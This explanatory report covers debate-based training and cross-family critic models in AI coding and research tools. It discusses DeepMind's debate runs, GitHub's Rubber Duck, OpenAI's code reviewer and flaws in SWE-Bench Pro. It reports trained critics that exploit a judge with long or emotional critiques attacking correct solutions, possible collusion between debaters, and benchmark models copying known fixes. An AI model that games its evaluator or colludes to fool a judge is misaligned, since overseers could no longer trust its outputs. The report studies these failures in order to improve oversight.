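At first the critic conceded many correct solutions, as instructed in its default prompt, but late in training it rarely conceded anything. It found real gaps in the generator's reasoning, but it also complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. Critics with an explicitly adversarial prompt ended up behaving the same way, so the reward determined the final behavior regardless of the prompt.

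In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic did much more damage. It wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge, which tended to trust longer arguments, sided with it on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. This would be expected if the critic always wins, because when the judge rejects all eight of the generator's solutions, each earns zero and the rewards no longer distinguish the best one.

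The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. All three limits worked, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. However, some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, training by debate will usually end with the critic exploiting the judge.

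They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which that did happen. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model debated problems from MATH, an older and easier dataset, before a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge accepted these criticisms.

The generator could improve while the judge got worse because training needs only a difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose a judge at first approves 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 30% and 5%. If 60% of solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 72% to 56%. Right solutions still receive six times as much reward as wrong ones on average, so the generator still learns to produce them. A generator that fools the judge is more harmful, because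 its wrong solutions can then receive as much reward as its right ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think is why the researchers in that experiment weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to report and can win only by inventing some. The DeepMind problems were harder, so a critic that looked for errors would often find one. The DeepMind team also used more capable models, updated all of the model's weights and limited the critiques. With so many differences, nobody can say which kept the critic from inventing errors.

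Prover-estimator debate, a different form of debate, has also run into trouble. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to put it into practice on questions about long texts. They studied misaligned incentives in a system whose rewards they had carefully matched to the theory's assumptions.

### Whether the critic has to learn

If trained critics tend to exploit the judge, a developer might prefer to train only the generator. Arcadia Alignment, a group that researches debate, tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, about 52,500 responses at a cost of roughly $500. A weaker open model judged the results.

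The group then used selection to simulate training. To imitate a better-trained critic, they drew ten critiques of a solution and kept the one that most lowered the judge's confidence. To imitate a better-trained generator, they drew up to 20 solutions and kept the one that best survived its critique. This let them strengthen the critic and the generator separately.

On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, as in the DeepMind runs. Adding an ordinary critic, without selecting among its critiques, reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment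 considers the value of a stronger critic an open question.

Stronger critiques did help on some of the programming problems, mainly by giving an input on which the code failed. One program used a formula for the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point of a branching tree. One critique checked the formula on several small trees and wrongly found it correct for all of them, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another critique used a tree with two branches, each one step long. It stated that the right value was 4, while the formula gave 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

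The formula is indeed wrong for that tree, but the correct value is 5. The walker takes two moves to reach one end and return, then three more on average to reach the other. The judge, which had to answer in a single word and so had no room to check, reached the right verdict because of an incorrect number.

A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests that extra critiques help mainly through averaging. Scoring a solution by the judge's average confidence over many critiques raised accuracy considerably, while choosing the harshest critique usually added little. The earlier formula for correlated panels implies that averaging many critiques from one model removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the model always makes. Averaging over critics from different families could remove more errors, but the analysis didn't include this.

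Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, by contrast, concluded that a critic has to learn alongside the generator. In their preliminary runs, using frozen models as critics gave results similar to or worse than training without any critic.

The difference in method could explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of 20 solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, so the generator can't learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next. Training allows this, and such tricks seem to transfer easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, mathematical skill learned from the true answers transferred much less well to new problems, but the ability to win the judge's approval declined less. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics required varies. A frozen critic presumably has constant weaknesses too, and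 a generator with enough practice can learn to avoid whatever the critic detects.

### A critic with its own training

The frozen critics seem to be the closest anyone has come to testing a separate critic in this kind of training, but they don't show whether a critic with different training would help. Kenton and colleagues don't describe which models they used, and because these critics were both separate and unable to learn, the effects of the two can't be distinguished. A critic from another model family that trains alongside the generator remains untested.

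A critic trained on different data could supply knowledge the generator lacks, which opposed rewards alone can't do. If the critic knew the rule on Sunday holidays and the generator didn't, the critic could object whenever the generator left the rule out, and the generator would learn to include it.

The critic in the DeepMind experiment already had knowledge it couldn't use. When the researchers rewarded it directly for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so fairly well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed them. A critic that knew more because of different training would face the same judge, so the gain may be small unless the judge can follow its critiques.

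A separate critic would also be harder to keep in balance with the generator. When the two share weights, each role can use the mathematics the other learns, but separate models can improve at different speeds. A critic that falls behind provides no more protection than a frozen one, and a critic that pulls ahead may win so often that the rewards become uninformative. Separate weights would double the memory needed for the model being trained, although they would stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning.

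Developers have trained separate critics where they had reliable information about the errors, as OpenAI did with inserted bugs. *MADA-RL* (2026) describes a way to train critics to be right where generators are wrong. The critic reads several generators' answers and gives its own, and its learning signal compares the two:

$$2 \times (\text{critic's correctness} - \text{generators' average accuracy})$$

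If one generator in four is right, a correct critic scores 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5. If three in four are right, a correct critic scores 0.5 and a wrong one scores −1.5. This rewards a critic most for being right where the generators are wrong, an advantage that training on different data is meant to provide. However, the method requires an answer key, and it can't show whether a separate critic would learn to exploit an AI judge, because the critic doesn't have to persuade one.

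The risk of collusion is another reason to use a separate critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that models with bad intentions could collude to fool the judge. Their approach relies on starting with a model that isn't inclined to collude. Training the critic differently might also make collusion harder, for the reasons Drexler gave.

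A developer with only one differently trained critic may do better to keep it out of training. If the generator trains against that critic, it may learn to make only the mistakes the critic misses, and the critic's later approval will be weaker evidence that the output is correct. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton similarly suggest measuring progress with a stronger judge that is not used in training. A critic from another model family could serve the same purpose, much as the second reward model did for Bai and colleagues.

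## Cross-model review in products

Coding tools have begun to include a critic model from a different AI company as an ordinary feature. The best-documented example is Rubber Duck, which GitHub added to its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, in April 2026. GitHub (2026) argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had while writing it, because its training hasn't changed. At launch, one of Anthropic's Claude models did the work and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed it.

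### How Rubber Duck works

Copilot can call the critic after drafting a plan, after a complex piece of coding, or after writing tests but before running them. It can also call the critic when it gets stuck, and the user can request a critique at any time. GitHub expects plan reviews to help most, since an early mistake affects everything built on it. For example, if Claude planned to calculate working days for payroll by counting the weekdays in a month and subtracting every public holiday, GPT-5.4 could point out before any code was written that holidays falling on weekends shouldn't be subtracted.

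According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic can read the project's files but can't edit them. For each problem, it describes the likely effect and suggests a fix. It sorts its findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. GitHub has configured it to ignore style and to report when it finds nothing wrong.

The main agent then decides what to do with the feedback, so it is both generator and judge. It gives the user a summary of the critique, not the full text. This may be fine for a product meant to help an agent finish its task, but it is a weak form of oversight. A generator that misunderstands a valid objection can dismiss it, and the user may have only the generator's account of the critique.

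In May, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions running on GPT models and made the newer GPT-5.5 available as a critic for Claude sessions. In June, GitHub (2026) made Rubber Duck generally available, with a command for calling it directly.

### Three quarters of an unknown gap

GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of large programming tasks from real software projects. By GitHub's own account, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, alone:

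$$\frac{\text{Sonnet with critic} - \text{Sonnet alone}}{\text{Opus alone} - \text{Sonnet alone}} = 74.7\%$$

The launch post doesn't give the three scores. If Opus led Sonnet by 12 percentage points, the critic added about 9. If Opus led by 4, the critic added about 3, and one point more or less for the pair would change the share of the gap closed to about 100% or 50%.

On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. On the hardest problems, the difference was 4.8%. GitHub doesn't say whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. If Sonnet solved 40% of the multi-file problems, for example, the pair would have solved 43.8% if the gain is in percentage points, or about 41.5% if it is relative.

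GitHub also describes three faults that the critic caught. A new scheduler would have started and immediately exited without running any jobs. A loop kept overwriting the same entry, so search queries lost three of their four categories without any error message. The third fault was that three files still read a stored value that the new code no longer wrote. Catching these faults doesn't seem to require knowledge that Claude lacks. Careful reading would probably reveal them, so another session of Sonnet might have caught them too.

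The 74.7% figure can't settle this, because the post reports no comparison with a second review by Sonnet at the same cost. Song's controlled comparison found that even two reviews by the same model catch more than one. GPT-5.4 may also simply be a better programmer than Sonnet 4.6. Several further tests would help to separate these explanations:

| Test | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Sonnet, with a new session of Sonnet as critic | How much of the gain comes from a second look? |
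| Sonnet, with Opus as critic | Does a stronger critic from the same family do as well? |
| GPT-5.4 alone | Would it have been better to give GPT-5.4 the whole task? |
| GPT-5.4, with Sonnet as critic | Does a different critic help even if it is no stronger? |

The first two tests should use the same checkpoints and computing budget as the original. GitHub acknowledges that a critique adds delay and model usage, but argues that it can reduce both overall by preventing failed attempts. GitHub gives no figures for either effect.

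### Broken tasks in the benchmark

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both groups reviewed only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes any broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

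*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's higher estimate is compatible with this because it also counts tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

Broken tasks distort GitHub's percentage only if they affect Sonnet, Opus and the pair differently. A task that all three fail lowers their scores equally and leaves the percentage unchanged.

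Lenient tests probably make the critic look less useful than it is. They accept incomplete fixes, so spotting a missing case doesn't improve the score if the faulty version would have passed anyway. Engineers identified lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Overly strict tests could have the opposite effect. Some require details that the task description never mentions, such as the exact name of a class (a named unit of code). A model can pass by guessing the name or by reproducing the original fix from its training data. If the fix was in GPT-5.4's training data but not in Claude's, GPT-5.4 could supply the name as the critic. That would be a benefit of different training data, but it wouldn't show that GPT-5.4 is better at finding faults in new code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company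 Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Without results for individual tasks, there is no way to tell whether these flaws raised or lowered Rubber Duck's score overall.

### A gate and a second draft

In March 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets its coding assistant, Codex, review work inside Claude Code, Anthropic's rival assistant. The plugin's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms (2026) reproduces, describe an ordinary review and an "adversarial" one, neither of which changes any code. The adversarial review questions the design and can focus on a particular risk, such as data loss.

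The plugin also has an optional review gate. When Claude is about to finish, Codex reviews its response, and if Codex finds a problem, Claude has to keep working. This gives the critic more power than Rubber Duck has, but it also means that each false alarm can lead to another round of work. OpenAI warns that the two models can get into a long loop that quickly uses up the user's allowance, and advises people to turn on the gate only if they plan to watch the session. The instructions don't include figures on how many faults Codex finds.

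Microsoft uses the same idea for research reports. In the Critique feature of its Researcher agent, GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews and improves it, so Claude is partly a second author. Microsoft says Claude's review strengthens the report's structure and completeness and checks that key claims have clear citations. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed the feature as in development, although customers in an early-access program could already use it.

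Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88%, higher than the next-best system, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The lead is nearly four times the stated standard error of 1.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

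But the comparison is between two different products, and Microsoft took the competitor's score from an earlier paper. Researcher might have better search tools or a better first draft. To isolate the effect of Critique, Microsoft would have to test Researcher with Critique, without it, and with GPT doing the second pass instead of Claude. The largest improvement was in the breadth and depth of analysis, according to longform.social's *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026). Claude may therefore have mainly added material, which is useful in a report but isn't the same as finding errors.

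### What developers do with the comments

The most detailed figures from everyday use come from OpenAI's automated code reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025). The reviewer isn't cross-family, since it is the same underlying model as the Codex generator, with additional training for review. It builds on CriticGPT but can also search the whole project and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped an ordinary GPT-5 model catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. A company could therefore improve its critic considerably by giving it this access, without changing the critic's training data.

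The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. OpenAI's programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Over 80% of the reactions people leave on the comments are positive, though people who ignore a comment may not leave a reaction.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want the following value to be as high as possible for each comment:

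$$P(\text{right}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose a correct warning about the payroll function saves an hour, checking any warning takes five minutes, and a false warning wastes another ten. A warning is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the fault would take only ten minutes to fix later, the chance has to be at least 75%. A differently trained critic that finds rare but serious faults may therefore be worth having even if most of its warnings are wrong, as long as it doesn't also warn about minor faults.

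The share of comments acted on is only a rough measure of accuracy. A busy programmer may ignore a valid warning or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. In Rubber Duck, where the generator decides whether to act, this share would mostly measure how often the two models agree.

OpenAI's figures also cover self-review. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on human code. The researchers consider this evidence that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's work. In a separate test on known bugs, however, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human code than of those in Codex's code. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster with less compute.

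Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would bugs that are harder to find. Reviewing both sets of code with an equally capable model from another developer would help distinguish the two explanations. If the outside model also did worse on Codex's code, the bugs there were probably harder to find. If it did equally well on both, Codex probably has some trouble finding its own mistakes.

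### Errors that leave no record

These figures exclude errors that every reviewer missed. If neither Claude nor GPT has learned the rule on Sunday holidays, neither will comment on the payroll function, and the company's records will look the same as if the code were correct. OpenAI's test on known bugs has the same limitation, because an earlier review model had flagged those bugs and people had confirmed them.

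If two reviewers' findings are independent, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The total number of errors should be about the number the first found, times the number the second found, divided by the number both found. In Song's main comparison, the models tended to miss the same errors, so this estimate is too low. It gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, but Song had planted 150. The two models had found 85 between them, so a company using this method would expect 17 errors to remain when there were 65.

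Later bug reports can reveal some of what every model missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes now need follow-up fixes, but they give no figure, and better generators could also be part of the reason. Having experts inspect a random sample of changes that all the models had approved would be a more direct check. It would take a lot of the experts' time, but far less than reviewing everything. It would also guard against teams starting to treat a clean review as a guarantee, a risk that Trębacz and colleagues take seriously.

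### Depending on a rival

Using a critic from another developer usually means sending the work to a second company. Before anyone can use Critique, an administrator has to allow Anthropic's models, and Anthropic acts as a subprocessor (a contractor that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code*, every review by the Codex plugin runs on OpenAI's infrastructure. A company may not want to send salary records or unreleased code to another supplier. The problem is worse for an AI developer that wants to check an unreleased model, since its closest competitor would see what the model can do. An open model running on the company's own computers would keep the data private, but it may be a weaker critic.

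The company also depends on the other developer to keep providing the critic. Copilot calls Rubber Duck only if a suitable second model is available, so a team that relies on it needs to know when no review took place. Critics can change quickly. GitHub tested GPT-5.4 in April and was offering GPT-5.5 by May, so its published result may not apply to the pairing customers now use.

Finally, the rival's model may not be good enough. In the experiments with untrained debaters, judges benefited only when the critic was better than they were at evaluating solutions. In Rubber Duck, the generator acts as the judge because it makes the final decision, so the strongest generators may have no critic that is better than they are. GitHub offers the feature with Opus as well as Sonnet, but its launch post reports results only for Sonnet. Now that Claude and GPT models review each other, the weaker of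 the two will sometimes be the critic. A weaker critic is better than a second self-review only if the errors it misses overlap little with those the generator misses.
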